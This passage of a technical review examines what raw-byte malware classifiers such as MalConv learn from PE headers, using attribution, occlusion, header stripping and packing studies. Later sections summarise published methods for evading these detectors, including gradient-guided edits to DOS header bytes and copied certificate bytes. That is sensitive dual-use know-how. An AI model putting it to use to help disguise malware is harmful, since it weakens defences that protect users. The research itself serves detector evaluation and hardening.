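The network also receives only the first 102,400 bytes of the worm, less than 3% of a file that is 3,723,264 bytes long according to Panda Security. When Coull and Gardner write that influential features occur throughout the input, they mean throughout those first 102,400 bytes.

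Even within it, the two levels of analysis show opposite trends. The strongest first-layer activations in malware were more spread out and less concentrated in the headers in the model with dropout than in the small model. The end-to-end evidence was scattered over the input in the small model, with many spurious benign segments, but concentrated on a few structures in the model with dropout. The first result covers 2,000 malicious files and the second only six, but the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that early activations show what decides the score.

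### How far the contrast with MalConv holds

Coull and Gardner say their results stand "in stark contrast" to those for MalConv, whose features they describe as mostly devoid of meaning. The contrast comes partly from different standards. Coull and Gardner count a cue as meaningful if it resembles a feature that malware analysts would choose, while Demetrio and colleagues asked whether it has any bearing on malicious behaviour. The Rich header and section names meet the first standard because analysts use them, but largely fail the second because Windows ignores both. In *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a later joint paper, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues list section names and the checksum among the FireEye network's meaningful features.

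The two studies also examined headers at different levels of detail. Demetrio and colleagues added up MalConv's attribution for the optional header as a whole and called the result somewhat misleading. Coull and Gardner examined individual fields in the same header and found that their network used the checksum and the certificate entry. MalConv may well use these fields too, since they are available to it and Raff and colleagues had shown that networks can classify malware from raw header bytes alone. Nobody had broken down MalConv's header attribution by field in a way that would settle the question.

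What remains of the contrast could have several causes:

| | MalConv study | FireEye study |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | One gated layer | Five layers with pooling between them |
| Input | First 1 MB | First 100 KB |
| Labelled training files | About 600,000 | 7.27 or 15.62 million |
| Comparison for attribution | Empty file | Real files, half of them malware |

Coull and Gardner blame MalConv's single convolutional layer and its global pooling. But according to *Adversarial EXEmples*, the FireEye network also applies global pooling after its last convolutional layer, so any architectural advantage must come from the earlier layers. Those layers preserve more information about position. If each round of pooling leaves a quarter of the positions, five rounds reduce 102,400 positions to 100, each of which summarises at least a kilobyte. One of these positions can combine most of a typical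 program's headers, including how far apart the fields are. Coull and Gardner think this is how the network detects a Rich header, which pushes the structures after it further into the file.

This mechanism is plausible, but they did not train a shallower network to test it, and they leave the effect of architecture to future work. Their evidence on the amount of data is also mixed. The zero-checksum cue was already present in the small model, and accuracy was lower with the doubled training set.

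Perasso and colleagues later compared copies of both architectures pretrained on EMBER. The aggregate scores were similar, but the two networks still read different lengths of each file.

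## Occlusion tests of which bytes matter

Attribution methods divide up a network's score for a file as it stands, whereas occlusion overwrites some bytes and compares the scores before and after. For a region $R$ and replacement bytes $r$, the effect is

$$\Delta_R = f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow r})$$

where $x_{R \leftarrow r}$ is the file $x$ with $r$ written over $R$. A positive value means that the original bytes gave a higher malware score than the replacement does. Occlusion needs only the detector's output, so it also works on commercial antivirus products.

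An occluded file may look like nothing in the training data, so a drop in accuracy can mean either that the network lost evidence or that it handles unfamiliar input badly. An experiment in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) helps to separate the two explanations. The accuracy of an ordinary MalConv fell from 98.70% on clean files to 65.54% at a noise level of 40%, where it classified nearly every file as malware. A copy trained on noisy input kept 94.76% accuracy. Most of the evidence had therefore survived the noise, and the ordinary model failed because the input was unfamiliar.

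If strange bytes push MalConv toward "malware", overwriting part of a malicious file with noise may not change the verdict, even when the noise has destroyed evidence.

### A binary search for the most important region

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, looked for a small region in each malicious file whose loss would make a detector call the file benign. Trying every position would be slow. A 2,048-byte region fits into a 1 MB file at 1,046,529 positions, and each one needs a run of the detector. Their search works like this:

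1. Overwrite the first half of the file and score the result. Then do the same with only the second half overwritten.
2. Keep the half whose loss lowered the malware score more.
3. Split that half in two and repeat until the region is no longer than 2,048 bytes.

Halving 1,048,576 bytes nine times leaves 2,048, so the search takes 18 detector calls instead of about a million. The final region has between 1,024 and 2,048 bytes, depending on the file's length. On average, it made up less than 0.5% of the file.

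The search can miss the most important region because it never returns to a half it has dropped. Suppose one header region adds 3 points of evidence for malware, while 50 regions in the second half of the file add 0.1 points each. Overwriting the second half removes 5 points, more than the header region's 3, so the search drops the header region in the first round and ends at a region worth about 0.1.

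Fleshman and colleagues replaced the regions they found with either random bytes or a stretch of a benign training file. The benign stretch should be harder for the networks, since they had been trained on those bytes with the label "benign". For comparison, the team also overwrote regions at random locations with random bytes, which they called undirected occlusion.

### Results for MalConv, n-grams and antivirus products

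Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv and an n-gram model on about two million files and ran the occlusion tests on 40,000 malicious ones. About 52 of these files (0.13%) evaded the n-gram model after occlusion. They plot MalConv's result without giving a number, but they say all three kinds of occlusion had almost no effect on its accuracy, which was 97.2% on the unmodified malware.

The four antivirus products, anonymous under their licences, did worse. AV1 detected the most malware before occlusion and lost the most detections after it. AV4 was the least affected but still lost some. Random bytes reduced these products' detections more in the regions the search had found than at random locations, so the search finds regions that matter to some detectors.

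In a separate test, Fleshman and colleagues edited 1,000 malicious files in ways that leave a program working. They picked at random from nine actions, such as renaming a section, appending bytes, adding an unused import or changing the header checksum, and applied up to ten to each file. They also packed the whole test set with UPX. The table gives both results, and its last column counts files that a detector caught before the edits but missed afterwards.

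| Detector | Malware detected | Same, packed | Benign files cleared | Same, packed | Evasions in 1,000 edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 74.8% | 3 |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 68.1% | 20 |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 94.3% | 97.0% | 783 |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% | between 215 and 783 |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 130 |
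| AV4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 215 |

The edits changed MalConv's confidence by less than 1% on average, and the few files that evaded it had already been close to the threshold. Some edits alter header fields that Coull and Gardner identified as cues in the FireEye network, including the checksum and the section names. If the nine actions were equally likely, a file that went through all ten rounds had a 69% chance of at least one checksum edit. MalConv's verdicts on these files evidently did not depend on a single such field. However, the edits did not rewrite the DOS stub or the linker version, and they never removed the headers as a whole.

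Raff and colleagues' counts left open whether MalConv treats packing as a sign of malware. The packing test shows that it does to some extent, since the share of benign files it flagged rose from 9.3% to 31.9% after packing. But it can't simply be classifying every packed file as malicious, because it still cleared two thirds of the packed benign files and missed slightly more malware than before.

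Fleshman and colleagues also inserted malicious code into 13,560 benign programs. MalConv flagged 17.6% of the programs before the insertion and 18.8% after. An n-gram model trained specifically to spot the insertions reached 97.6% accuracy, so they left traces that a model could learn. MalConv's verdict evidently depended much more on the rest of the file than on the inserted code, but the rest of the file includes the program's original code as well as its headers.

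### Did the search ever reach the headers?

Fleshman and colleagues infer from the occlusion results that the two models use features spread through the whole file. This inference is reasonable for the n-gram model but much weaker for MalConv, because they ran the search only on the n-gram model and then gave the altered files to the other detectors. They expected the critical regions to overlap but did not check, so nobody knows what would have happened if the search had targeted MalConv's own most important region.

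They also don't report where the search ended. If it often ended at the start of the file, MalConv worked without the headers in many of the 40,000 cases, which would be good evidence that it doesn't need them. If it usually ended in the imports or the code, the test provides almost no evidence about headers. Undirected occlusion provides even less, because a 2,048-byte region at a random position in a 400 KB file overlaps the first 1,024 bytes only about once in 400 tries.

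Even a search on MalConv itself could miss a reliance on headers if the code contains the same evidence. MalConv may also classify the random replacement bytes as malicious. The benign replacements avoid this second problem and still changed almost nothing, so they are better evidence here.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Instance Attack*, extended the search and aimed it at MalConv. They cut each file into pieces of 4 to 8 KB, overwrote pieces with zeros, and fitted a linear model to the scores:

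$$g(m) = \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if piece $j$ is intact and 0 if it is zeroed, so $w_j$ estimates how much the piece adds to the malware score. About 94% of the pieces had weights below 0.1, and only 0.5% had weights above 0.2. In half of the files, the code sections held about 50% of the weight. Perasso and colleagues later found a similar share of squared attribution in code, but the two quantities are different and the match may be a coincidence.

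Sun and colleagues' list of sections doesn't include the headers, and a first piece of at least 4 KB would mix them with thousands of bytes of the first section anyway. More seriously, the training malware came from a Microsoft collection whose files have no PE headers, while the benign files came from ordinary Windows software. If the benign files kept their headers, MalConv could have separated the classes by the presence of a header alone.

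MalConv seems not to have treated every file with headers as benign. Sun and colleagues also tested it on 88 malicious files from VirusShare that did have headers, and it caught 68 of them, when that rule would have missed them all. So MalConv can learn to recognise malware without ever seeing a malicious file's headers, at least within the same nine malware families. However, it was less accurate than on the original test set, where it scored 96.1%. It detected 77% of this malware and flagged 11% of a benign sample.

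Blanking headers can give misleading results for detectors that use features extracted by a parser, such as the LightGBM tree model in the same study. Without the headers, the parser can't locate the imports or the sections. For one malicious file, the first 4,096 bytes had a weight of 0.93 in this model, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies on false causes. But the 0.93 probably includes much of what the model had learned about the rest of the file.

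### Occlusion on networks that view files as images

Several researchers have run occlusion tests on networks that treat a file as a greyscale image, with one pixel per byte. Most of these networks sort malware into families instead of separating it from benign software. A header can help tell two worms apart without helping to tell a worm from a text editor, so the results don't carry over directly to MalConv.

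Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, trained such a network on 15 families and compared occlusion with SHAP and a class activation method. The important regions varied by family:

- For AntiFW, a catch-all label for trojans, all three methods pointed to the PE header. An average image of the family suggests why, since the header is the only part that doesn't look obfuscated.
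- For the worm Debris, the area just after the header mattered more. Files in this family have an unusual empty stretch there.
- For Lamer, the methods found no consistent region, although the network classified the family reasonably well.

On packed files, the network relied less on the top of the image and more on the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues attribute this to the packer, UPX, which rewrites the headers and sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so the end of the file remains recognizable. The network's precision fell from 93.4% to 39.5% on packed files, which suggests that the overlay was a poor substitute for the headers and sections.

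De Jonge's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (2026), reached a different ranking. De Jonge trained an image network on 14 classes, two of them benign, and scored each section of a file with three attribution methods. For Windows programs, .rdata, .data and .eh_frame scored highest. A compiler generates the exception-handling tables in .eh_frame, so the network may have learned to recognise the compiler.

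De Jonge then checked the rankings by occlusion. Zeroing each family's three top-ranked sections cut accuracy from 99.93% to below 50%, and replacing them with random noise had a similar effect. Zeroing three sections chosen at random cut accuracy to roughly 72%, so about 28 points of the drop come from losing any three sections, either because they all hold some evidence or because the network had never seen images with black bands. Only the rest of the drop supports the rankings. For Grad-CAM, one of the three methods, this remainder is more than half of the drop, since zeroing just its two top-ranked sections cut accuracy to 38.55%.

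This study counted the PE header as one of eleven sections. Its table lists the ten that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and the header is not among them, so it must have ranked last. Grad-CAM was too coarse here for that ranking to be strong evidence against header reliance. De Jonge shrank every file to 224 rows of pixels, and the Grad-CAM map has only seven rows at the layer used. Each map row covers about a seventh of the file, so a 1,000-byte header shares its score with the bytes around it.

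### Stripping headers and retraining

Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closest to a header-blanking test of MalConv in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*. They removed header and debugging information that programs don't need to run. They first did this only to the malware in the test set, then trained a new MalConv on stripped malicious and benign files. Training used 12,000 files, and the test set had 3,000 malicious files from 2020 and 2,817 benign ones from Windows installations.

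| Training files | Test malware | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 88.47% | 46.93% | 56.67% |
| Original | Stripped | 84.02% | 27.37% | 34.37% |
| Stripped | Stripped | 87.01% | 33.97% | 45.80% |

The second row shows that the stripped information affected MalConv's output. The third row shows that retraining recovered two thirds of the loss in AUC but only a third of the loss at 1% false positives. The AUC result alone would mean that the original network did worse mostly because the stripped files were unlike those it was trained on.

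The stricter figures are also noisy. When Abusnaina and colleagues combined stripping with removing appended bytes and resetting the unused bytes between sections, detection at 1% rose seven points to 40.75%. Further cleaning should not give a network more evidence, so the gain may well be chance variation between training runs. The threshold also depends on only about 28 benign files.

In a second experiment, they used MalConv to distinguish downloaders from spyware. Stripping the test files lowered its accuracy on downloaders from 85.6% to 71.1% but raised it on spyware from 84.2% to 89.8%. The stripping shifted the network's predictions toward spyware more than it reduced their overall accuracy. After they retrained MalConv on stripped files, its combined F1 score was 85.98%, slightly above the original 84.79%, so the original model had used information that it didn't need for this task.

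Stripping leaves all the fields that Windows needs and removes debugging information that may lie far from the headers. These results therefore concern a program's optional details, only some of which are in the headers.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, provide evidence on how much a network could learn without the headers. They trained MalConv on single 512-byte chunks from random places in a file. The network then classifies every chunk of a file separately, and the majority label becomes the file's label. This method reached 96.06% accuracy, compared with 96.96% for a MalConv that reads whole files.

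Headers of 1,024 bytes fill two chunks, and a 235 KB file has about 460, so the headers have almost no effect on the vote. Rewriting two chunks can change the difference between the malware and benign votes by at most four. Ties count as malware, so if malware leads by four or more votes, no change to the headers can flip the verdict. Gibert and colleagues computed such guarantees for a rewritten stretch anywhere in the file. For 95.36% of the test files, the verdict was correct and no change to a single stretch of up to 1% of the file could alter it. In any file over 100 KB, a stretch of that size can cover headers of 1,024 bytes.

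In this collection, the rest of the file holds enough information to replace the headers almost completely. An ordinary MalConv trained on the same files might still rely more on the headers, since nothing in its training forces it to use other bytes. The test files were also later files from the same collection as the training files, and Raff and colleagues had found that networks trained on chunks did much worse on new data.

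### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested a trained raw-byte model on files with only the headers blanked, or retrained such a model with only the headers removed. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) proposes masks that separate headers from code and data, but only as future work and for image networks.

The experiment would take little work, because the altered files only have to pass through the network and never have to run. MalConv's design also makes it possible to avoid the problem of unfamiliar input, because each window's activations depend only on its own 500 bytes. In the example file from the first section, the headers end at byte 695 and filler follows up to byte 1,023, so the first two windows contain all of the headers and no code. Swapping these two windows between a malicious and a benign file with the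 same layout produces files in which every window comes from a real file and only the combination of windows is new.

A full test would compare several versions of each malicious and benign file: one with its headers exchanged, one with its code sections exchanged, and one with both exchanged. Exchanging headers between two malicious files would serve as a control, because it also separates headers from the rest of their original file but doesn't change the class of the headers. Further versions could exchange only the DOS header and stub, to separate the effect of bytes that Windows ignores from the effect of those it needs. The researcher would record the network's output before the final sigmoid as well as the verdict, because a file that scores 0.9999 can lose much of the evidence against it and still have a score that rounds to 1.

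Retraining would then show whether the network needs the headers or merely prefers them:

| Effect of exchanging the headers | Accuracy after retraining without headers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Much lower | The headers hold evidence that the rest of the file lacks |
| Large | About the same | The network prefers the headers but could use other evidence |
| Small | About the same | The network doesn't use the headers, or the code backs them up |
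| Small | Much lower | Unlikely, and a reason to check the training |

Exchanging both headers and code would help clarify the ambiguous third row, since it removes both copies of any redundant evidence at once. Retraining would have to include several networks with headers and several without, each started from different random weights, because Abusnaina and colleagues' figures suggest that chance alone can move detection by several points. It would also need test files from a different source, because a network trained without headers might show no loss of accuracy on a collection as easy to separate as Canale's.

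## What header bytes reveal and why training favours them

In *Learning the PE Header*, Raff and colleagues trained networks on only 328 header bytes from each file, the reverse of blanking the headers. This input excluded the DOS stub, the Rich header, the names of imported functions and all the code.

### Classification from 328 bytes

Raff and colleagues compared five models. The most accurate was a fully connected network, which has separate weights for each of the 328 positions. An LSTM, a network that reads the bytes in order and keeps a running summary, was less accurate. Two ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and Extra Trees, used 115 features that a parser had extracted from the same headers. The fifth model was linear and used byte 3-grams without their positions. Raff and colleagues trained all five on the same 400,000 Group B files as the first MalConv, whose results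 they reported separately. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, Group A | AUC, Group A | Accuracy, Group B | AUC, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, headers | 90.8% | 0.977 | 83.7% | 0.914 |
| Extra Trees, headers | 86.4% | 0.972 | 80.7% | 0.861 |
| LSTM, headers | 84.2% | 0.967 | 77.5% | 0.867 |
| Random forest, headers | 78.9% | 0.968 | 82.3% | 0.912 |
| 3-grams, headers | 71.2% | 0.914 | 77.8% | 0.873 |
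| MalConv, whole file | 88.1% | 0.985 | 89.6% | 0.958 |

The header network beats MalConv on Group A only in accuracy. MalConv has the higher AUC on both collections, and AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. The header network's accuracy on Group A varied widely between training passes while its AUC stayed stable, and Raff and colleagues report the best of 35 passes. Accuracy in the worst pass was 54.1%, but recalibrating that version with 20 labelled Group A files raised it to 93.3%.

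Bytes outside the header add little on Group A, where MalConv's AUC is less than one point higher than the header-only model's. On Group B the gap is 4.4 points. The 90.8% result doesn't show that headers are better evidence than whole files.

The 3-gram model was given the same bytes as the fully connected network but not their positions, and its AUC was four to six points lower. Information about where a byte sits in the header therefore seems to help, although the 3-gram model was also linear, which may explain part of the gap.

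### What the most important fields record

Raff and colleagues ranked the parsed fields by how much they helped Extra Trees to separate the training files. The measure for a field $s$ in one tree is

$$\mathrm{MDI}_s = \sum_{t\,:\,s_t = s} p(t)\,\Delta G(t)$$

where $s_t$ is the field that the tree uses at split $t$, $p(t)$ is the share of files that reach the split, and $\Delta G(t)$ is the drop in Gini impurity. Impurity is zero for a group with only one class and highest for an even mix. The table gives the average over all trees, scaled so that the top field gets 1.

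| Field | Importance | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| DLL flag | 1.00 | Whether the file is a library or a program that starts on its own |
| Certificate table size | 0.42 | Whether someone signed the file |
| Terminal Server flag | 0.34 | Whether the linker marked the program as suited to shared remote-desktop servers |
| Export table size | 0.33 | How much the file offers to other programs |
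| .NET header size | 0.23 | Whether the program needs Microsoft's .NET runtime |
| Subsystem | 0.21 | Whether the program uses windows or a console, or is a driver |
| Debug table size | 0.18 | Whether the build left debugging records |
| .NET header position | 0.15 | Same as .NET header size |
| Import table size | 0.12 | Roughly how many libraries the program imports from |
| No-exception-handler flag | 0.09 | Whether the program declares that it doesn't use Windows' structured exception handling |

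These fields describe how and for what purpose a file was built, not what it does when it runs. Three of the top four may largely record one fact, whether the file is a library. Libraries have the DLL flag, usually have an export table, and normally lack the Terminal Server flag, which Microsoft's linker sets by default on programs but not on libraries. The checksum, a cue in the FireEye network, is not among the ten, and the DOS header fields had almost no importance.

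Raff and colleagues examined the LSTM's attention weights to see whether a network learns similar things from raw bytes. The LSTM bases its decision on a weighted average of its states after each of the 328 bytes, so the weights show which states count most. The 70 bytes with the highest weights included parts of all ten fields except the export table's size. The researchers take this overlap as support for the claim that the network learned meaningful features.

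This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Most of the ten fields take up eight byte positions, four in 32-bit programs and another four in 64-bit ones, so 70 bytes drawn at random would touch about six of the fields. The most complete match was the whole .NET entry of 64-bit programs, but the LSTM may have been picking up section names instead. The optional header of a 32-bit program is 16 bytes shorter, so the same eight positions hold the name of its first section, such as .text or UPX0. The parsed features did not include these names, so the comparison between networks and trees was not quite even.

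An attention weight also applies to an LSTM state that summarises every byte read so far. Raff and colleagues noticed that the weight often fell on a field's most significant byte, and they suggest that the network was checking for large values. But PE files store that byte last, so it is also where the LSTM has first read the whole field.

### Cues that hold in only one collection

Raff and colleagues also trained the tree models on Group A, whose benign training files came almost entirely from Windows installations. The header fields were enough for the random forest to score 99.5% on Group A's test files, but the distinction it learned mostly failed on Group B's, where it scored 71.5%. Its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.728, so a different threshold could not have restored its performance.

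An earlier n-gram study by Raff and colleagues, which used whole files, shows the cause more clearly. Several of the first six-byte runs that their model selected from Group A were pieces of "Microsoft Corporation". A model using only ten runs reached 91% in cross-validation. The full model scored 99.6% on Group A and 68.1% on Group B. In effect, models trained this way tended to classify files that did not come from Microsoft as malware. They flagged 39% of the benign files from Cygwin and MinGW, two collections of programming tools, and 43% of those from a freeware site, although these files were in the training set.

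The company's name is normally stored in the version information among a program's resources, so a model can learn this artefact even if the headers are blanked. We also do not know which header fields the random forest used to recognise Microsoft's files, because Raff and colleagues report field importance only for training on Group B.

The DLL flag can become a cue for a classifier when a dataset has many more benign libraries than malicious ones. For *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) combined files from EMBER and a security company. The combined set had 4,005 benign libraries and 598 malicious ones, and they removed the libraries because of this skew. A classifier trained on the uncorrected files could have learned that a library is probably benign. The .NET programs were also skewed, with 10,681 benign and 2,808 malicious, but Aghakhani and colleagues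 removed them because one of their tools could not analyse them. Group B may have had similar skews, which would help explain why the DLL and .NET fields rank so high, but nobody has published its proportions.

### Why training may settle on headers

MalConv receives one label for a file of up to two million bytes, with no indication of which bytes justify it. Raff and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty of the task. Max pooling restricts the training signal further, because each file adjusts a filter only through the window where that filter's output was largest. If that window is in the header early in training, the filter may become better tuned to headers and more likely to select them again. The design makes this possible, but it remains conjecture because no study seems to have tracked which windows are selected during training.

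Headers also have a regular structure, in which the same field has the same meaning in every file. The results for 3-grams suggest that fixed positions help a header-only network. These results transfer poorly to MalConv, though, because Raff and colleagues cut out the PE headers and attached them directly to the DOS header, so the DLL flag was always in byte 87. In a complete file, the flag is 23 bytes after the start of the PE signature, and its position depends on the pointer to that signature. It is in byte 255 if the pointer is 232 and in byte 151 if the pointer is 128, and MalConv has different weights for these two positions. Whether regular structure draws MalConv to the headers remains untested.

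Further evidence supports the idea that malware and benign software have most code in common, so that code offers little to learn from. When Raff and colleagues trained networks on random chunks of files, only about one in ten networks became usable, and averaging predictions across several chunks of a file did not help. But Gibert and colleagues successfully trained MalConv on chunks, so the difficulty depends on the collection of files or the training method.

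To test what kind of evidence code contains, Zak and colleagues disassembled it and trained models on sequences of instruction names. These reached an AUC of up to 0.89 on Group B but only 0.33 to 0.41 on Group A, which is worse than guessing. A single instruction name can stand for several machine-code forms, and when they kept these forms separate, the AUC on Group A rose to between 0.64 and 0.73. Byte n-grams from the code sections had reached 0.946. So code does contain evidence that carries over to new files, but less of it seems to come from the sequence of operations than from their encoding, which depends on the operands and sometimes on the compiler. These experiments used n-gram models, and a network with 500-byte windows could learn more.

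### What packing hides and what it leaves

Packing could push a classifier toward the headers by making the code unreadable. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this directly, though with random forests. They packed 50,724 programs with nine packers, leaving out the files on which a packer failed. For each packer, they trained separate forests on single families of features. With opcode n-grams (short sequences of instructions), accuracy was about 50%, or chance, for three packers and between 66% and 89% for the other six. With 28 features from the PE headers, it was above 90% for all nine.

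The header evidence that survived packing had little to do with malicious behaviour. For eight of the packers, the most important header feature was the size of the initialized data. Although the underlying programs were the same, malware had larger values than benign files after packing with five of these packers and smaller values with the other three.

Headers keep this information only if the packer preserves it. Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program and appends it to a standard loader, so the header features are identical in every packed file. A random forest still reached 72.67% accuracy by using file size and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. When the researchers removed those two features and selected new n-grams and strings from a balanced set, accuracy fell to 50%.

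A detector trained on a biased mix of files can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware. A random forest trained on unpacked benign files and packed malware flagged 23.4% of packed benign files but only 2.6% of unpacked benign ones. In another experiment, the benign training files were packed with four packers and the malware with the other five. When Aghakhani and colleagues swapped the packers for the test, accuracy never rose above 12.57%, because the forest had learned to recognise packers. They report similar findings for MalConv but discuss only the forests' results. Fleshman and colleagues provide better evidence for MalConv, whose false alarms more than tripled when benign files were packed.

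Labels can introduce the same bias. Aghakhani and colleagues used Themida, a commercial packer, to pack 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, and 564 of them were flagged by more than ten scanners on VirusTotal. Since EMBER's benign class excludes any file that a scanner flags, the public copy of MalConv may have learned from few benign programs packed this way.

Packing helps distinguish malware from benign files much more in some collections than in others. *ViPER* (2026) examines 200,000 files and labels 76.2% of the malware and 73.1% of the benign files as packed, counting installers as well as packers. In that collection, calling every packed file malicious and every other file benign would be right only 51.6% of the time.

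Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, varied this mix across six sets of 8,792 files drawn from Aghakhani and colleagues' collection. Half of each set was packed malware, and the share of packed files in the benign half rose from zero to 100% across the sets. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on extracted features and explained it with TRUSTEE, which fits a small decision tree to imitate a model's outputs. The features in the tree suggest which ones the model uses.

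When no benign file was packed, the top feature in four of five runs was the string QQSV, which is also the machine code for four push instructions. Mohammed and Zhang trace this instruction sequence to Microsoft's compiler. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files but in fewer than 380 of the malicious ones, whose code was compressed or encrypted. When the benign half included packed files, the top feature was usually a byte sequence from digital certificates. In one set, the top sequence occurred in 63% of the benign files and 4% of the malware. Certificate bytes still ranked first when every file was packed, and XGBoost showed much the same pattern.

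Certificates are stored in the overlay, but the optional header records their size, and Raff and colleagues ranked that field second in importance. The headers and the overlay can therefore provide redundant evidence that a file is signed.

Mohammed and Zhang conclude that 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. That share depends on how they sorted the features, since they count opcode n-grams as behaviour but QQSV, also a sequence of instructions, as a compiler artefact. Their additional test on EMBER is less convincing. In two of three runs, the imitation tree gave all the importance to a single feature, which differed between the two runs. A tree that simple can hardly reproduce an XGBoost model with 500 trees, so the result may reflect TRUSTEE more than the classifier. Neither TabNet nor XGBoost received raw bytes, and the study did not test MalConv.

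In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the first 50,000 raw bytes of each file. They grouped the test files by entropy, which runs from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Below 7, the transformer flagged at most 2.07% of the benign files in any group. Between 7 and 8, it flagged 14.24% of benign files and missed only 0.08% of the malware. They conclude that it had learned to associate extreme entropy with malware.

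The composition of that group makes the result less surprising. The reported error rates imply that about 4,700 of its 5,011 files (94%) were malicious, compared with 57% of the whole test set. If the training files were similar, training probably biased the network toward labelling such files as malware. The network may also have relied on cues other than entropy, because packers change section names and sizes in the headers too, and the study did not separate these effects. Eljamal and Hendawi trained a MalConv for comparison, which was 95.71% accurate, but they did not break down its errors by entropy, so their finding about entropy doesn't extend to MalConv.

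### Which header cues a malware author can change

Whether relying on headers is a problem depends on which bytes the detector uses. Some bytes, such as the letters MZ, are the same in every PE file, so they can't help distinguish malware from benign files, although integrated gradients can still assign them importance. Most of the DOS header varies little, which fits its near-zero importance in the tree model.

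Other fields are informative but easy to forge, such as the linker version, the section names and the checksum of an ordinary program. The Terminal Server flag is nearly as easy to change. Clearing the no-exception-handler flag is usually harmless, but setting it can break a program that needs its handlers. A detector that relies on these fields may classify ordinary malware well, because most malware authors have not tried to disguise these fields, and still be easy to evade.

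Fields that Windows enforces are harder to change. Windows won't start a file with the DLL flag as a program of its own, so a malware author who wants to imitate a library has to build one and get another program to load it. An ordinary program also can't pass for a .NET program just by filling in the .NET entry, because Windows would then look for a .NET header that isn't there. Enforced fields are not necessarily better evidence of malice, though, and the DLL flag's importance may still come from a skewed collection of files. Packers also rewrite many enforced fields automatically, including the import table and the section sizes, so changing them may take no more than running a packer.

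How hard it is to fool a detector with a certificate depends on what the detector checks. A valid signature requires a certificate from a recognised authority, or a stolen one. But MalConv can't verify signatures. It receives only the bytes of the certificate and the header entry that points to it, and a malware author can copy both from a signed program. The copied signature would be invalid, but Windows normally runs ordinary programs without a valid one.

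## Evasion by changing header bytes

The 58 bytes between the letters MZ and the pointer at offset 60 are the easiest part of the headers to change, because a program runs the same whatever their values. In a 2019 study, Demetrio and colleagues found nonzero attributions there in one malware sample. They also changed only these bytes in 60 malicious files, and MalConv then classified 52 of the files as benign.

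### The 58-byte result

The method uses the gradient of MalConv's malware score with respect to the embedding of each of the 58 bytes. The gradient gives the direction in which a byte's eight embedding numbers would have to move to lower the score. A file can hold only real byte values, so the search picks one whose embedding lies close to that direction. Because replacing a byte is a larger change than a gradient can reliably describe, the search recomputes the gradient with the new bytes in place and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5 or the search reaches a fixed limit.

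If the 60 files were a random sample, a success rate of 87% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 93%. They came from two public collections, theZoo and Das Malwerk, so the uncertainty for malware in general is larger. The study doesn't compare the chosen values with random ones in the same positions, which would have shown how much the choice of values mattered.

Computing the gradient also requires the network's weights. Demetrio and colleagues had them because they attacked the public 1 MB copy of MalConv. An attacker facing a commercial detector normally doesn't have them, and must either optimise the bytes against another network and hope they also evade the detector, or submit many versions of a file and track how the score changes.

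Dasgupta and Osman (2021), in *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries*, repeated the attack on 306 Windows files from the archive vx-underground. They used the same public MalConv and the original team's software, so they tested the result on new files but not on a new network. Changing the DOS header evaded MalConv more often and faster than either of two methods that add bytes to the file, although one of those succeeded almost as often. Most files needed at most three rounds. Dasgupta and Osman read the example plotted in 2019 as needing about 150, and they could not explain the difference.

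None of their three methods worked on a file that MalConv scored at 100%. They leave this unexplained too, but rounding may be the cause. When the input to the final sigmoid exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1. Small changes to the file then leave the score at 1 and the gradient at 0, so a search guided by either can't tell which changes help. Some other DOS header might still change the verdict on such a file.

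### Larger edits and a second architecture

*Adversarial EXEmples* added the FireEye network to the comparison. Demetrio and colleagues used versions trained on EMBER and on a proprietary collection of 16.3 million files, with either linear or nonlinear (ReLU) activation functions. They set every detector's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of benign files. The table gives the thresholds and the share of unmodified malware in the EMBER test set that each detector caught.

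| Detector | Training files | Threshold | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | EMBER | 0.99 | 92% |
| FireEye network, linear | EMBER | 0.97 | 93% |
| FireEye network, ReLU | EMBER | 0.99 | 95% |
| FireEye network, linear | Proprietary | 0.94 | 49% |
| FireEye network, ReLU | Proprietary | 0.92 | 50% |
| Decision trees on extracted features | EMBER | 0.49 | 96% |

These thresholds make evasion easier than it was in 2019. A file that scores 0.995 now evades MalConv if its score falls to 0.98, whereas the 2019 attack had to bring it below 0.5. Scores of 0.99 and 0.5 correspond to 4.6 and 0 before the sigmoid, so the 2019 attack had to lower the pre-sigmoid output by another 4.6. The two studies' success rates for MalConv are therefore not comparable, and the earlier rate is more impressive given its stricter criterion.

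The team attacked 104 malicious files, an enlarged version of the 2019 set. Of these, 46 are packed. EMBER also contains 37 of the files, so the detectors may have seen some during training. The results below are for attacks with full access to the neural network.

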